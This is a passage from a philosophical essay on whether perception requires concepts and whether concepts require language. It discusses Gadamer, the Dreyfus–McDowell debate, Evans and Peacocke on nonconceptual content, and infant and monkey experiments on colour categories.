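A defender of premise 2 could answer that *graspable* is a concept, since the child treats spoons and toys as graspable too. But reaching for a cup shows only that she has a concept in the loose sense of being able to sort things, and premise 3 looks false if "concept" is used in that sense.

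Gibson's theory is less convincing for things with a social purpose. He says that a postbox affords posting letters for people who live in a community with a postal system. Someone who knew nothing about letters might see a slot that a hand could fit into, but could not see that it was for posting letters. So perhaps some of the meaning in adult perception depends on concepts, even if seeing a cup as graspable does not.

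### Gadamer on language

Hans-Georg Gadamer, who studied with Heidegger, gave language a much larger role. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he says that "perception always includes meaning" and calls pure seeing and pure hearing abstractions. He also holds that all understanding is interpretation, which takes place in the medium of language. His most famous sentence is "Being that can be understood is language."

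On a strong reading of Gadamer's sentence, people understand things only through words. Richard Rorty read it this way in 2000, taking Gadamer to mean that we never understand anything except under a description. If perceiving a cup involves understanding it, then on this reading a creature without words could not perceive one. On a weak reading, Gadamer means that people can go on to talk about whatever they understand. This leaves open whether understanding it already involved words, and whether creatures that can't talk understand anything.

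Gadamer later explained that the sentence implied that we can never completely understand what there is. This suggests he didn't mean that everything is language, but it doesn't settle which of the two readings of "understand" is right. Other passages seem to claim more than the weak reading allows. He says that interpretation has a verbal form even when its object isn't verbal, and that a musician who interprets a piece by playing it still relies on language. He may mean that musicians share a life in which people discuss what they do, so we can always ask a pianist why she slowed down at a certain point. That is plausible for pianists, but we can't infer anything from it about creatures that never share such a life.

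One objection is that people understand many things they can't say. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone can know how a clarinet sounds and be unable to say it. A person may see at once that a friend's smile is forced without knowing what gave it away. Gadamer knew that words often seem inadequate, especially in front of a great work of art. He replied that people can only complain about the limits of language in language, which can always be extended to meet the complaint.

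Gadamer's reply supports only the weak reading. Wittgenstein agrees that there is a great deal to say about a fine aesthetic difference, and that "This word fits, that doesn't" can start a long discussion. But he also describes a writer who rejects one word after another because each "simply isn't right yet". To reject them, she must have some grasp of what she wants to say before she has found the right words. Someone who favours the strong reading could reply that only a speaker could be in her position. That may well be true, but making language a precondition of this kind of understanding doesn't answer the objection that not everything she understands is already in words.

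### Dreyfus and McDowell on skill

McDowell took from Gadamer the idea that learning a language transforms how a person perceives. Hubert Dreyfus drew a different lesson from Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. In a 2005 address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that when people act skilfully they respond directly to a situation, without mentally representing it or their goals. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, give playing tennis, brushing one's teeth and driving to the office as examples of what he had in mind. Dreyfus liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later.

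In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) borrows an example from Merleau-Ponty in which our hand is already adjusting to the shape of the door handle as we get up to leave a room. Dreyfus called this "absorbed coping". He says that he doesn't see the doorknob as a doorknob at such moments, even implicitly. Yet the movement isn't a mere reflex, because it is aimed at the doorknob and can succeed or fail. He also distinguishes affordances from what he calls solicitations. A door is an affordance because it offers a way out whether or not anyone wants to leave. It becomes a solicitation only when a person is on her way out and it draws her hand.

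Dreyfus finds the same view in Heidegger. When a carpenter notices that a hammer is too heavy for the job, she is using a concept, but while the work goes well she isn't aware of the hammer as anything. If so, premise 1 is false of much of what skilled people do. Heidegger probably wouldn't agree. According to *Being and Time*, simply seeing a tool already involves understanding and interpreting it. Dreyfus admits that Heidegger thought human beings, unlike animals, always deal with things as things, but says this is a claim about the structure of human existence, not about what absorbed activity is like.

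One of Dreyfus's examples was Chuck Knoblauch, who played second base for the New York Yankees. Knoblauch had been an outstanding fielder, but he began to throw wildly to first base. He could still make difficult plays that left him no time to think, but he failed at easy ones that gave him time to consider his throw. Dreyfus concluded that thinking had disrupted a skill that worked well without it. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), he also used such cases to argue against McDowell. If a good throw already involved concepts, thinking about the throw would add nothing different in kind, and it would be hard to explain why it does so much harm.

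McDowell replied that Dreyfus had the wrong idea of concepts. They can be as tied to a situation as the thought that this hammer is too heavy for this job, and need not be general rules that a person consults from a distance. They can also be at work when nobody is reflecting. Dreyfus accepted that he had misunderstood McDowell about concepts being tied to situations. McDowell also said that even when Knoblauch threw well, he knew what he was doing, because he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. He thought Knoblauch went wrong when he tried to control movements that had been only parts of the throw, as if each were an action of its own. Dreyfus found this explanation convincing, but still thought that ordinary self-monitoring was enough to spoil a good performance.

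The disagreement between Dreyfus and McDowell then came down to whether an ability can be at work when nobody is using it. Dreyfus thinks the idea that it can is confused. People use their abilities on particular occasions, and it doesn't follow that those abilities pervade everything else they do. Someone who can speak French isn't speaking it while she ties her shoes. Van Mazijk (2014), in *Kant, Husserl, McDowell*, answers for McDowell by asking whether a person could open a door in the usual way without knowing how doorknobs work, what is behind the door or why she wants to go there. Probably she couldn't, but she might have needed this knowledge to acquire the habit and get up from her chair without it being part of how she perceives the doorknob.

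The evidence about experts doesn't clearly favour either philosopher. A review of the 2013 essay collection *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises the debate for resting on little empirical research. One contributor to the collection, the philosopher and former ballet dancer Barbara Montero, points out that Knoblauch never blamed his trouble on thinking. She describes dancers who whisper instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh" to themselves. *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes* (Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues, 2011) reports an interview with an elite cricketer who tells himself "watch the ball, play straight" as the bowler is about to release the ball. A batsman may have less than half a second to hit a ball travelling at 140 kilometres an hour, so words can accompany even very fast skills, contrary to what Dreyfus supposed.

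However, elite batsmen don't keep their eyes on the ball. They look away, to the spot where they expect it to bounce, earlier than novices do. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the cricketer's phrase works as a nudge that helps coordinate his movements rather than an instruction he follows. This is awkward for McDowell's claim that experts know what they are doing. They may know their purpose, such as getting a runner out, and still be wrong about how they achieve it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that such reasons are too general to explain why a player made a particular movement at a particular moment.

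McDowell could reply that people needn't be able to describe every detail of what guides them. He requires only that they could form a concept for any aspect of their experience. Taylor Carman, another contributor to the collection, doubts even this. He argues that people in conversation respond to subtleties of tempo, mood and timing that help to guide what they say, but that they can't easily pick out and think about. His doubt resembles the objection to Gadamer, and the difference between what people have put into words and what they could put into words is again crucial.

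McDowell has another possible reply, because Dreyfus is unclear about whether absorbed coping involves experience at all. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, notes that Dreyfus compares absorbed coping to flying along a radio beacon, where the pilot hears a warning only when the plane strays off course. On the beam, Dreyfus says, "there is no experience at all". If the same is true of reaching for the doorknob, the example can't refute a claim about what experience is like. If people do experience the doorknob as drawing their hand, Dreyfus needs to explain why they aren't taking it to be something, such as within reach. Zahavi thinks both philosophers tie the mind too closely to concepts and reasons, and that skilled adults, infants and many animals have experiences of their own that require neither concepts nor language.

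Others have tried to combine the two positions. Bergamin (2016) argues in a doctoral thesis that practical experience of a kind we share with other animals must be translated before it can be used conceptually, but that in humans this experience and concepts depend on each other. Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, says that at least some of our bodily abilities are integrated with a grasp of what counts as a reason for what. Both proposals describe the cricketer better than either pure reflex or constant thought does. Skilled adults are poor test cases for premise 2, because anyone who reaches absent-mindedly for a doorknob already has the concept of one, and it is hard to prove that the concept plays no part in the action.

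## Arguments for perception without concepts

Someone who sees a thing as being some way but has no concept for that way would be a better test of premise 2 than the skilled adult. The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that we are all in this position when we look at colours. McDowell edited the book after Evans's death.

### What "nonconceptual" means

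Evans proposed a test for having a concept, the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that the cup is red, and who also has the concept of being cracked, must be able to think that the cup is cracked. On this view, concepts are abilities that a thinker can recombine. Evans held that the information we get from our senses doesn't have to pass this test. Cermeño-Aínsa (2024), in *What Is It Like to Be in a Pure Perceptual State?*, uses failure of the test as the criterion for nonconceptual content.

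Evans seems to have thought that this information stays unconscious until it reaches a system that thinks and applies concepts. If so, conscious seeing still requires a thinker, and his view doesn't support the claim that the dog sees the cup. Later writers such as Christopher Peacocke and Michael Tye dropped this condition and applied the idea to conscious experience.

Some states plainly represent things for which the person has no concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of processing registers "zero-crossings". These mark places where the brightness of an image changes sharply, and hardly anyone has the concept of one. A conceptualist can accept this, because the dispute is about how things look to the person, and a stage of processing in the brain is not a person's experience.

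### States and contents

Suppose Anna looks at a paint chip of a particular shade, red27. A paint chemist who knows every shade by number believes, without looking, that the chip is red27. The chemist couldn't have this belief without the concept of red27. Riki Heck distinguished the "state view", that Anna can have her experience without that concept, from the "content view", that her experience and the chemist's belief have different kinds of content.

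In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck objects that a central argument for the content view supports only the state view. That argument starts from the fact that people can see shades for which they have no concepts. Heck writes that, as an argument for a different kind of content, this "seems a complete non-sequitur". The conclusion doesn't follow if, as Robert Stalnaker holds, the content of any state, whether a belief or a perception, is the set of possible situations in which it would be accurate. The set of situations in which the chip is red27 has no concepts in it, so Anna and the chemist could share that content and differ only in what it takes to be in their states.

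Josefa Toribio tries to close the gap by arguing that a description of a state's content should be faithful to how the world seems to the creature, which depends on what the creature can do. If Anna has no concept of red27, it would be wrong to include that concept in the content of her experience. This is persuasive for anyone who accepts the faithfulness requirement, but Stalnaker's theory doesn't meet that requirement even for beliefs.

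We can test premise 2 without settling this dispute. If Anna can see the chip as red27 without having the concept red27, then she isn't using that concept, whatever kind of content her experience has.

It matters more whether the premise is about having concepts or using them. In *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, Schmidt points out that people need an address to have a German bank account, but this requirement doesn't explain what a bank account is. Similarly, it might be true both that only creatures with concepts have experiences and that having an experience doesn't consist in using concepts. So a defender of premise 2 has to show more than that perceivers have the right concepts.

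The premise could mean that Anna needs a concept for every way the chip looks, or only that she needs some concept, such as *red* or *thing*. The argument that only language users perceive needs only the weaker reading, because premise 3 implies that a creature without language has no concepts at all. Much of the literature is about adults who have many concepts but lack one for a particular shade. Such cases can show that we lack concepts for some of what we see, but not that anyone could see without any concepts.

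### Two red chips

If a second chip, red29, is next to red27, Anna can see that they differ, but she would call both red and has no names for the two shades. Estimates of how many colours people can tell apart are usually well over a million. Researchers make these estimates by measuring the smallest differences people notice between patches side by side. English has eleven basic colour words, and Evans doubted that anybody has "as many colour concepts as there are shades".

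The difference between the chips also affects whether Anna's experience is accurate. If a lamp made the red27 chip look exactly like red29, her experience of its shade would be inaccurate. So her experience seems to present the chip as having a specific shade for which she has no concept.

These numbers would refute premise 2 if it required a word for every shade, but few conceptualists require that. Connolly, in *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, imagines a child who has grown up in the wild without language and lives by fishing. The child knows which fish taste good, which keep to shallow water and which dart away at a slight movement. Connolly thinks this child has a better claim to the concept of fish than a schoolgirl who has learned the word "fish" but often applies it to the wrong things. If he is right, having few colour words doesn't show that we have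 few colour concepts.

In hearing, too, people can tell apart far more than they can identify. According to *Just noticeable differences*, people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can tell many thousands apart. They are no better than other trained musicians at hearing that two notes differ.

The same text raises the possibility that our skill at comparing things misleads us about how precise our perceptions are. A single chip may look less specific than the figure of a million suggests, and we may notice a fine difference only when two chips lie side by side and we can see an edge between them. This would weaken the argument but not remove the problem, because Anna sees a particular difference between the chips and has no general concept for that either.

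### "That shade"

McDowell replied in *Mind and World* that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as those we express with colour names. While Anna looks at the chip, she can also think of its colour as "that shade". This demonstrative concept depends on a sample in view and can be as precise as the sample. She can use it to think that the shade is darker than a tomato, or that it would suit the kitchen. Bill Brewer defended the same reply.

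McDowell added that the concept must last, if only briefly, after the sample is gone. Otherwise, he thought, Anna would be like a man in one of Wittgenstein's examples, who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. McDowell describes a woman who remembers the colour of a rose and wants to paint her walls that shade. She has the shade itself in mind, not just a description such as "the colour of the rose I saw on Tuesday".

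Sean Kelly's *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001) uses what he calls the re-identification condition against McDowell. Under this condition, a person has the concept "that shade" only if they can reliably recognise the shade when it appears again. Kelly accepts the condition because of an imaginary case. A man can always tell a triangle from a square when he sees both. He then sees the same triangle ten times in a row and has to say each time whether it is the shape that was on his left before. He says yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks we would have to conclude that the man has no concept of "that shape".

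Kelly then replaces the shapes with two similar greens. The man can always tell that they differ when he sees them together, but when he is later shown only one, he does no better than chance at saying which it is. So he sees a difference between the shades without having demonstrative concepts for them. Kelly thinks this happens to anyone who has chosen paint. You prefer one of two chips, drop them both, and can't tell which you liked.

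McDowell claims that experience must be conceptual, so Kelly needs to show only that someone could tell shades apart without being able to recognise them later. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, cites the philosopher Diana Raffman for the stronger point that people's memory for properties like shade is in fact much coarser than their ability to tell them apart. He adds that a perfect memory wouldn't help McDowell, because a shade already looks a specific way on first sight, when nobody could yet recognise it. Even a person with no memory for shades could show how a colour chip looks to her by matching it to an identical one on a chart in front of her.

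Kelly considers several replies a conceptualist could make. One is that nobody could be like the man with the greens, but how well people remember shades is a question for experiment. Another is to deny that the man has experiences of the two shades, but that would make conceptualism true by definition. Kelly is less sure how to answer someone who claims that the man has a single experience, which presents "that difference" between the chips. He tentatively answers that people can also see that two pairs of chips differ by different amounts, and might fail to recognise those differences later.

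The conceptualist's best option is to give up the memory requirement. Brewer considered revising it in 2005, and Philippe Chuard has argued that no version of it is necessary. Kelly himself grants that, while the chip is in view, Anna can compare "that shade" with the colours of an apple and a Burgundy wine. That seems enough to satisfy the Generality Constraint. The man with the triangle seems not to know which shape he saw, but he may have had the concept for a moment and then lost it, just as people can understand a long sentence and be unable to repeat it.

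Even without the memory requirement, demonstrative concepts may not fit experience exactly. Suppose Anna can't tell shade *a* from *b* or *b* from *c*, but can tell *a* from *c*. If "that shade" covers everything she can't tell apart from *b*, it covers both *a* and *c*, which look different to her. Kelly also points out that a white wall looks different where the sun falls on it, although we see it as white all over. "That colour" picks out the same white in both places, so it misses something about how the wall looks. Peacocke, who agrees with Kelly that experience has nonconceptual content, thinks this objection fails because a conceptualist can add concepts for the lighting.

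### What picks out the shade?

In 2000, Heck raised a different objection, known as the priority argument. When Anna thinks "that shade", something must make her thought about red27 and not about red29. The obvious answer is that the chip looks red27 to her. But McDowell holds that the chip looks this way to her partly because her experience involves the concept "that shade". If the concept gets its meaning from the experience, it can't also give the experience its content. As Joseph Levine puts it, "the seeing is prior to the demonstrating".

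Brewer replied that the objection treats the experience as a cause and the concept as its effect. In his view neither comes first, since seeing the shade just is having an experience whose content includes the concept "that shade". The sample can then determine which shade the concept is about. This works for ordinary seeing, but Heck also asks about a person who hallucinates a shade that doesn't exist in nature and that she has never seen, so there is no sample to determine which shade the concept is about. A conceptualist could say that she is aware of the shade even though nothing has it, but then this awareness seems to do what the concept was meant to do.

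Peacocke gives other reasons to think that experience comes before concepts. Someone who hears a clarinet may think "That's beautiful", meaning its timbre, and only later learn the general concept of timbre. Two people can see a shape in the same way, though one thinks of it as "that rectangle" and the other as "that straight-sided figure". If "that shape" contains the concept *shape*, a child would need the general concept to see any particular shape, which is hard to believe. McDowell could respond that a bare "that" is enough, but Peacocke argues that a bare "that" refers to a thing's colour, shape or timbre only because of the way the thing looks or sounds.

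In *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, Settegast (2023) says that most philosophers now seem to think the nonconceptualists have won this argument, and tries to show otherwise. "Hylomorphism" is the Aristotelian idea that a thing is a unity of matter and form. Settegast argues that McDowell's critics confuse the content of an experience with its sensory form. When someone watches a magpie hop about, the colours and sounds change, but the content of the experience, *magpie*, stays the same. The sensory detail is finer than any concept, but this isn't a problem for conceptualism if the detail isn't content.

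This also lets Settegast answer the priority argument. Suppose Anna has so far seen a whole patterned carpet simply as blue. When she thinks "this blue", she divides her concept *blue* and so comes to see one part of the carpet as a distinct object of attention. She forms the concept and gains the new content in one act, using sensory detail that was already there. Settegast also drops the memory requirement, since the act already has a pattern that Anna could in principle repeat.

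But the sensory detail seems to have the defining feature of content, which is that it can be accurate or inaccurate. Before Anna thinks anything as specific as "this red", red27 can look to her exactly like red29, and so look a way that it isn't. She could reveal the mistake by picking the wrong match from a chart. Settegast holds that sensory differences affect whether an experience is true to the world only when the perceiver's concepts mark them. If mismatches like Anna's count as errors, the nonconceptualist has most of what Evans wanted.

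Even if "that shade" fits every shade perfectly, it doesn't follow that people see by means of such concepts. Annalisa Coliva and José Luis Bermúdez have stressed that McDowell's reply only blocks an argument against conceptualism. It shows that Anna can form a concept for any shade she sees, just as she can photograph anything she sees without needing a camera to see it. To support premise 2, the reply would have to show that she couldn't see the shade without the concept.

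### Lowering the bar for concepts

Connolly defends conceptualism without appealing to demonstrative concepts. He says someone has the concept of a shade if, in ideal conditions, they can consistently identify things of that shade as being of that type. This requires more than telling two shades apart, but not a word for the shade. He argues that the visual system does this classifying before anything becomes conscious. For example, people with blindsight can guess, much better than chance, whether a shape is an X or an O. So the visual system has already classified every colour that reaches consciousness, and the perceiver has a concept of it in that sense.

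The experiments give good evidence that the brain sorts shapes and colours without our knowledge. But telling an X from an O is a much coarser task than identifying one shade among a million. Even if the visual system can identify shades that precisely, it may do so automatically, as it does when it registers zero-crossings, and nobody thinks the perceiver uses a concept for that.

Connolly's definition also makes premise 3 false. He says a machine that classifies square things as square has the concept of a square, so the camera that puts the cup into category 41 would also have some concepts. Premise 2 may be true in his sense of "concept", but it no longer helps show that perceiving takes language.

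### Pictures, maps and a waterfall

Other arguments are meant to show that experience represents the world in a different way from thought. If they succeed, they cast doubt on premise 2 even for people who have concepts for everything they see, because those people might not use the concepts in seeing.

Fred Dretske distinguished between digital and analog ways of carrying information. The sentence "The cup is red" carries the information that the cup is red in digital form, because it carries no other information about the cup except what follows from its being red. A colour photograph can't show that the cup is red without also showing its particular shade and something of its shape, so it carries the same information in analog form. Nonconceptualists compare experiences to photographs and beliefs to sentences.

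But Dretske's distinction between analog and digital form depends on which piece of information we ask about. The sentence "The cup is scarlet" carries the information that the cup is red in analog form, because it also specifies the shade. A photograph carries the most specific information it contains in digital form, because it adds nothing further. On this definition, experiences may differ from beliefs only in being more detailed.

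Heck's argument is better because it concerns structure, not the amount of detail. Someone who believes that her laptop is grey and that her car is grey uses the same concept twice, and she can tell that she does. Suppose she then looks at a grid of a hundred patches in various shades of blue, in which the top left patch exactly matches the bottom right one. She may see both patches clearly and still not know whether they look the same, so it doesn't seem to her that she is using one concept of a shade for both.

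Heck suggests that vision may represent sameness of colour only within small, connected areas. A person could then see that *a* matches *b* and that *b* matches *c*, but not be able to see that *a* matches *c*. Her perception would violate the Generality Constraint, because she could perceive *a*, *c* and sameness of colour but not combine them freely. Heck compares perception to a mental map of a city. Unlike a belief, a map can't represent that the museum is either here or there, and it has no negation. Heck presents these ideas about vision as conjectures for psychologists to test.

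McDowell's revised 2008 view partly answers this, because it no longer treats experience as structured like a sentence. But it requires only that concepts be available for what a person sees, which doesn't support premise 2.

Cermeño-Aínsa objects that nobody has isolated a purely picture-like stage of perception. In one experiment, people could recognise the kind of thing in a picture that appeared for only 13 milliseconds in a rapid series. In a replication, the figure was 53 milliseconds. If perception involves concepts so quickly, there is little time for a stage without them. But such a stage could be short, so the speed of recognition doesn't show whether one came first.

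Peacocke has argued that perception of distance is "unit-free". Anna sees the cup as a definite distance away, but not as a certain number of inches or centimetres away. This doesn't add much to the argument about shades, because thoughts can be unit-free too. She can think that the cup is "that far away", which raises the same dispute as "that shade".

Peacocke's positive theory is more useful. In 1992 he proposed specifying what an experience represents by saying how the space around the perceiver would have to be filled for the experience to be accurate. We start from the perceiver's body and its directions of front, left and up, and say for each point around it whether there is a surface there and, if so, its colour and orientation. Peacocke calls this scenario content. A theorist might describe it with angles and numbers, but Anna doesn't need to understand those to have the experience.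 In *Yes, We Can*, Schmidt argues that scenario content suits experience well because we experience ourselves as in the middle of the world we perceive.

Peacocke accepts that a description of how space is filled leaves something out. Ernst Mach noticed that we can see the same figure as a square or as a diamond. The figure fills the same space either way, but we see it as symmetrical about lines through the middle of its sides when we see a square, and about lines through its corners when we see a diamond. Similarly, a listener who hears middle C together with the F sharp above it may hear the upper note as the seventh of a scale or as the fourth, depending on the key the music suggests, even if they know no music theory.

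These examples bear on premise 2 as stated, because the listener takes the interval one way when he could have taken it another, and he seems to have no concept for either. A conceptualist could reply that he has simpler concepts, such as that of a note about to rise. Perhaps he does, but the only reason to think he must have them is that premise 2 requires it.

Tim Crane's argument uses the waterfall illusion. If you stare at a waterfall for a while and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards and also to stay where they are. Crane concluded in 1988 that the experience has a contradictory content, since it presents the rocks as both moving and not moving. He thought nobody can have a belief with a contradictory content, so the experience can't have the kind of content that beliefs have.

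D. H. Mellor disputed this the same year. One possible reply is that the experience has two contents, one about motion and one about position, and that each is consistent by itself, just as a person can hold two beliefs that conflict. Another is that the contradiction appears only when we add that anything that moves must change its place, which we know from having the concept of motion. The illusion does show that an experience can contain an obvious conflict that a thinker would try to remove. But the Müller-Lyer lines already showed that experiences don't respond to reasoning as beliefs do, and this is compatible with the view that concepts are at work in both experience and belief.

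### Learning a concept from what one sees

The strongest argument against premise 2 is about how people acquire concepts. Peacocke describes a girl who learns the concept *pyramid* by being shown pyramids. Her experience must be enough to justify calling the thing she sees a pyramid, or she couldn't learn the concept by looking. But her experience can't already involve the concept, because then she wouldn't need the lesson. Peacocke concludes that she sees the thing as having the shape of a pyramid before she has the concept.

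A conceptualist can reply that a child learning the concept *pyramid* sees a pyramid by means of simpler concepts, such as *flat*, *edge* and *point*, and builds the new concept from these. Settegast's account of "this blue" is similar, since it starts from a general concept that the person already has. These replies are plausible for pyramids and shades of blue. But the child must also get *edge* and *blue* from somewhere, and the same question applies to them. Eventually we reach concepts that she either learned from experiences that involved no concepts or didn't learn from experience at all.

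Sellars held that children get their first concepts by being trained to use words, but it is unclear how a child could learn what "blue" applies to if nothing yet looked any way to her. Adina Roskies argues that conceptualists, who deny that perception is possible without concepts, have to treat observational concepts as innate, which she finds unacceptable. It would be strange if people were born with the concept of a pyramid, but conceptualists might need only a few innate concepts, perhaps including *object* and *edge*, from which children could build the rest.

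If babies learn their first concepts from what they see, then perception doesn't require concepts. The best reply is probably that babies have innate concepts. But newborns have no language, so if they have concepts, then concepts don't require language. The only way to hold both that perception requires concepts and that concepts require language is to accept the view Sellars held in 1956, that babies sense things but don't perceive them as being any way at all.

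In 1992 even Peacocke argued against what he called the Autonomy Thesis, which says that a creature with no concepts at all can still represent the world. He thought then that people see much that they have no concepts for, but only because they have other concepts. Bermúdez argued that we need the thesis to explain the behaviour of creatures without language, and by 2002 Peacocke had changed his mind. He now thinks that the perception of animals and infants is the most important reason to believe in nonconceptual content.

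## Perceivers without language: animals, infants and people with brain damage

Anyone who accepts both premise 2 and premise 3 must say either that a baby looking at a cup doesn't really perceive it, as Sellars's 1956 view implies, or that the baby already has some language. Experiments can show what creatures without language do with what they see, though we can't use them to decide what the word "concept" should mean.

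### Colours before colour words

Children learn colour words late. Charles Darwin wrote in 1877 that he had once thought his children were colour-blind, because they knew the names of all common objects but couldn't learn the names of colours. In 1980 the psychologist Mabel Rice taught two- and three-year-olds the difference between "red" and "green", and most of them needed more than a thousand trials over several weeks. The American philosopher Ned Block describes both cases in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023).

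Babies group colours long before this. In *Biological origins of color categorization*, Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017) showed babies the same hue repeatedly, then put a new hue beside it. Babies tend to look longer at something new, so a baby who ignored the new hue was grouping it with the first. The team tested 179 babies aged four to six months, according to Live Science's *Babies Can Sort Colors Before They Learn the Words for Them*. They used 14 hues of equal lightness and showed 13 pairs to separate groups of babies, according to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*. The babies divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and these divisions matched common ones in the vocabularies of 110 languages of nonindustrialised societies.

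*Infant Color Categories* (Franklin, 2013) describes a 1976 experiment in which four-month-olds treated two colours as the same, although in some cases the difference between them was about 20 times the smallest the babies could detect. The babies therefore weren't just failing to see small differences.

E. J. Green (2024), in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, objects that babies in these experiments compare a new colour with one they remember, so the grouping might happen in memory and not in perception. Other experiments depend less on memory. Babies turn their eyes to a coloured patch faster when the background belongs to a different colour category than when it is another shade in the same category, even if the patch differs equally from both backgrounds. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, measured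 blood oxygen in the brains of five- to seven-month-olds. It rose in areas towards the back and sides of the head when a display alternated between green and blue, but not between two greens.

Green thinks that even these results don't prove that babies perceive categories. Their visual systems may treat a few typical shades as more likely than others, so that nearby shades look closer to the typical ones than they are. A slightly greenish blue would then look bluer and a slightly bluish green would look greener, which would make them easy to tell apart. This could happen without anything in the baby's mind that stands for blue in general. But Green's explanation doesn't support the view that all perception requires concepts, because if it is correct, babies see particular shades, a little distorted, without using any category.

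Monkeys provide better evidence for premise 3. Four-month-olds have spent months among people who talk and who choose their toys and clothes, so culture might have influenced their categories. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, therefore tested four macaques, whose colour vision is almost the same as ours. A monkey saw a coloured spot, waited up to 0.9 seconds after it vanished, and then earned a reward by looking at the matching colour among four options. Across 209,456 trials with 64 colours, the monkeys showed no shared colour categories. Their mistakes at first seemed to reveal two, one peach and one teal, but the uneven spacing of the colours used in the experiment explained the pattern better. Garside and colleagues conclude that shared categories need something like language.

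Other researchers have reported colour categories in pigeons, chicks and goldfish, so the question remains open. If Garside and colleagues are right, their monkeys saw shades well enough to remember and match them without words, and apparently without sorting them as we do. In the easiest trials, the monkeys picked the matching colour between about 86 and 94 percent of the time. One monkey also had a colour category of its own, which suggests that an animal can form a category without language, although it may need language to share one.

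### Does a baby have the concept red?

Block uses the infant experiments against premise 2. He argues that babies between six and eleven months old perceive colours in categories but don't normally think or reason with colour concepts.

Block's main evidence comes from experiments in which objects disappear behind screens. Teresa Wilcox used a screen only just wide enough to hide one object. When a ball went behind it and a box came out, babies of four and a half months looked longer than usual, as if surprised. When a red ball went in and a green ball came out, babies didn't look longer until they were eleven and a half months old. In another experiment, two objects came out from behind a screen one after the other and went back. When the researchers lifted the screen, twelve-month-olds looked longer if one of the objects had the wrong shape, but not if it had the wrong colour. He concludes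 that babies of this age see colours but don't use them to form expectations.

Wilcox also found that babies could learn to use colour. Even babies of seven and a half months looked longer when a red ball turned into a green one if they had first watched someone pour salt with a red cup and hammer a peg with a green one. Block thinks this training may have given them something like a colour concept. Green thinks it more likely that they already had the concept and learned from the cups that colour mattered.

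Green's best evidence is a 2009 experiment by Zsuzsa Kaldy and Erik Blaser. They first found a colour difference and a shape difference that attracted the attention of nine-month-olds equally. They then hid an object behind a screen for two seconds and revealed a different one. The babies looked longer after either kind of change than after no change, and they stayed interested in the colour change for longer than in the shape change. So babies notice colour changes if these are striking enough. They may ignore smaller ones for a good reason, since a ball seems to change colour when it rolls into the shade.

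Kaldy and Blaser's result weakens Block's argument considerably, but accepting Green's alternative doesn't save both premise 2 and premise 3. If babies see colours without colour concepts, premise 2 is false, at least for colours. If nine-month-olds have colour concepts, they have them about two years before they know the words, so premise 3 is false. Older children provide more evidence against premise 3. Nancy Soja found that many two-year-olds who could only guess at colour words could use colour to tell their own toy from the experimenter's.

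Even if babies lacked every colour concept, Block's argument wouldn't show that a creature with no concepts at all could perceive, because the babies may still have concepts of shape or of objects.

### One object or two

The best infant evidence in favour of premise 3 comes from Fei Xu and Susan Carey's "Infants' Metaphysics" (1996). A toy duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a ball came out from the other side and went back. An adult would conclude that there were two toys behind the screen. When the screen dropped to reveal only one, twelve-month-olds looked longer than usual, but ten-month-olds didn't. The younger babies did expect two toys if they had seen both at once, so they could keep track of two things, but they didn't use the difference between a duck and a ball to work out that there were two.

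Babies begin to understand names for things at about this age, and ten-month-olds whose parents said they knew words for the objects did better. In 2002 Xu tested whether names made the difference. When she said "Look, a duck" and "Look, a ball" as the toys appeared, nine-month-olds expected two toys. When she called both toys "a toy", the babies didn't. Playing a different tone for each toy didn't help either. Babies seem to infer from two names, but not from two other sounds, that there are two kinds of thing.

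Laurie Santos and colleagues found in 2002 that rhesus monkeys can distinguish kinds of food without words. The monkeys watched an experimenter put one kind of food into a box, then reached in and found another. They kept searching for longer than monkeys who had found what they expected. Because the two foods looked different, the monkeys might have been responding only to appearance. In 2007 Webb Phillips and Santos therefore used pieces of different fruits that looked alike, and the monkeys still searched longer when the kind had changed.

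Babies also do better in simpler tasks. Wilcox's youngest group noticed when a ball turned into a box. In research by Melissa Kibbe and Alan Leslie that Block mentions, six-month-olds forgot what a hidden object looked like but still remembered whether it was a human or an artefact. This is hard to explain unless they represented the object as belonging to a general category that didn't depend on its appearance, which is much of what people mean by a concept.

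Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds may not be entirely without language, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from them. According to *The nature of label-induced categories*, babies seem to use simple linguistic symbols at some point between six and nine months. The monkeys, though, have no words at all. A defender of premise 3 would have to say that the monkeys have only a practical grasp of food, which doesn't combine with other thoughts as concepts do. Santos's experiments don't rule that out, but if it is true, the monkeys take things to be of different kinds without using concepts, and premise 2 is false.

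A baby could see a duck without the word "duck", even if she needs the word to think of it as a duck. The ten-month-olds who failed Xu and Carey's test still followed the toys with their eyes. In Renée Baillargeon's 1987 "drawbridge" experiment, even babies of three and a half and four and a half months expected a box to go on existing out of sight. They watched a screen swing back and forth, and then looked longer when it seemed to pass through a box hidden behind it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke takes results like this as evidence that babies have a concept of an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opposite view, that a baby's way of tracking objects fails Gareth Evans's test for concepts because it works only for tracking objects and she can't combine it freely with other ideas. On either view, the babies took the box to be solid and still there without having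 a word for it.

### Burge's criterion

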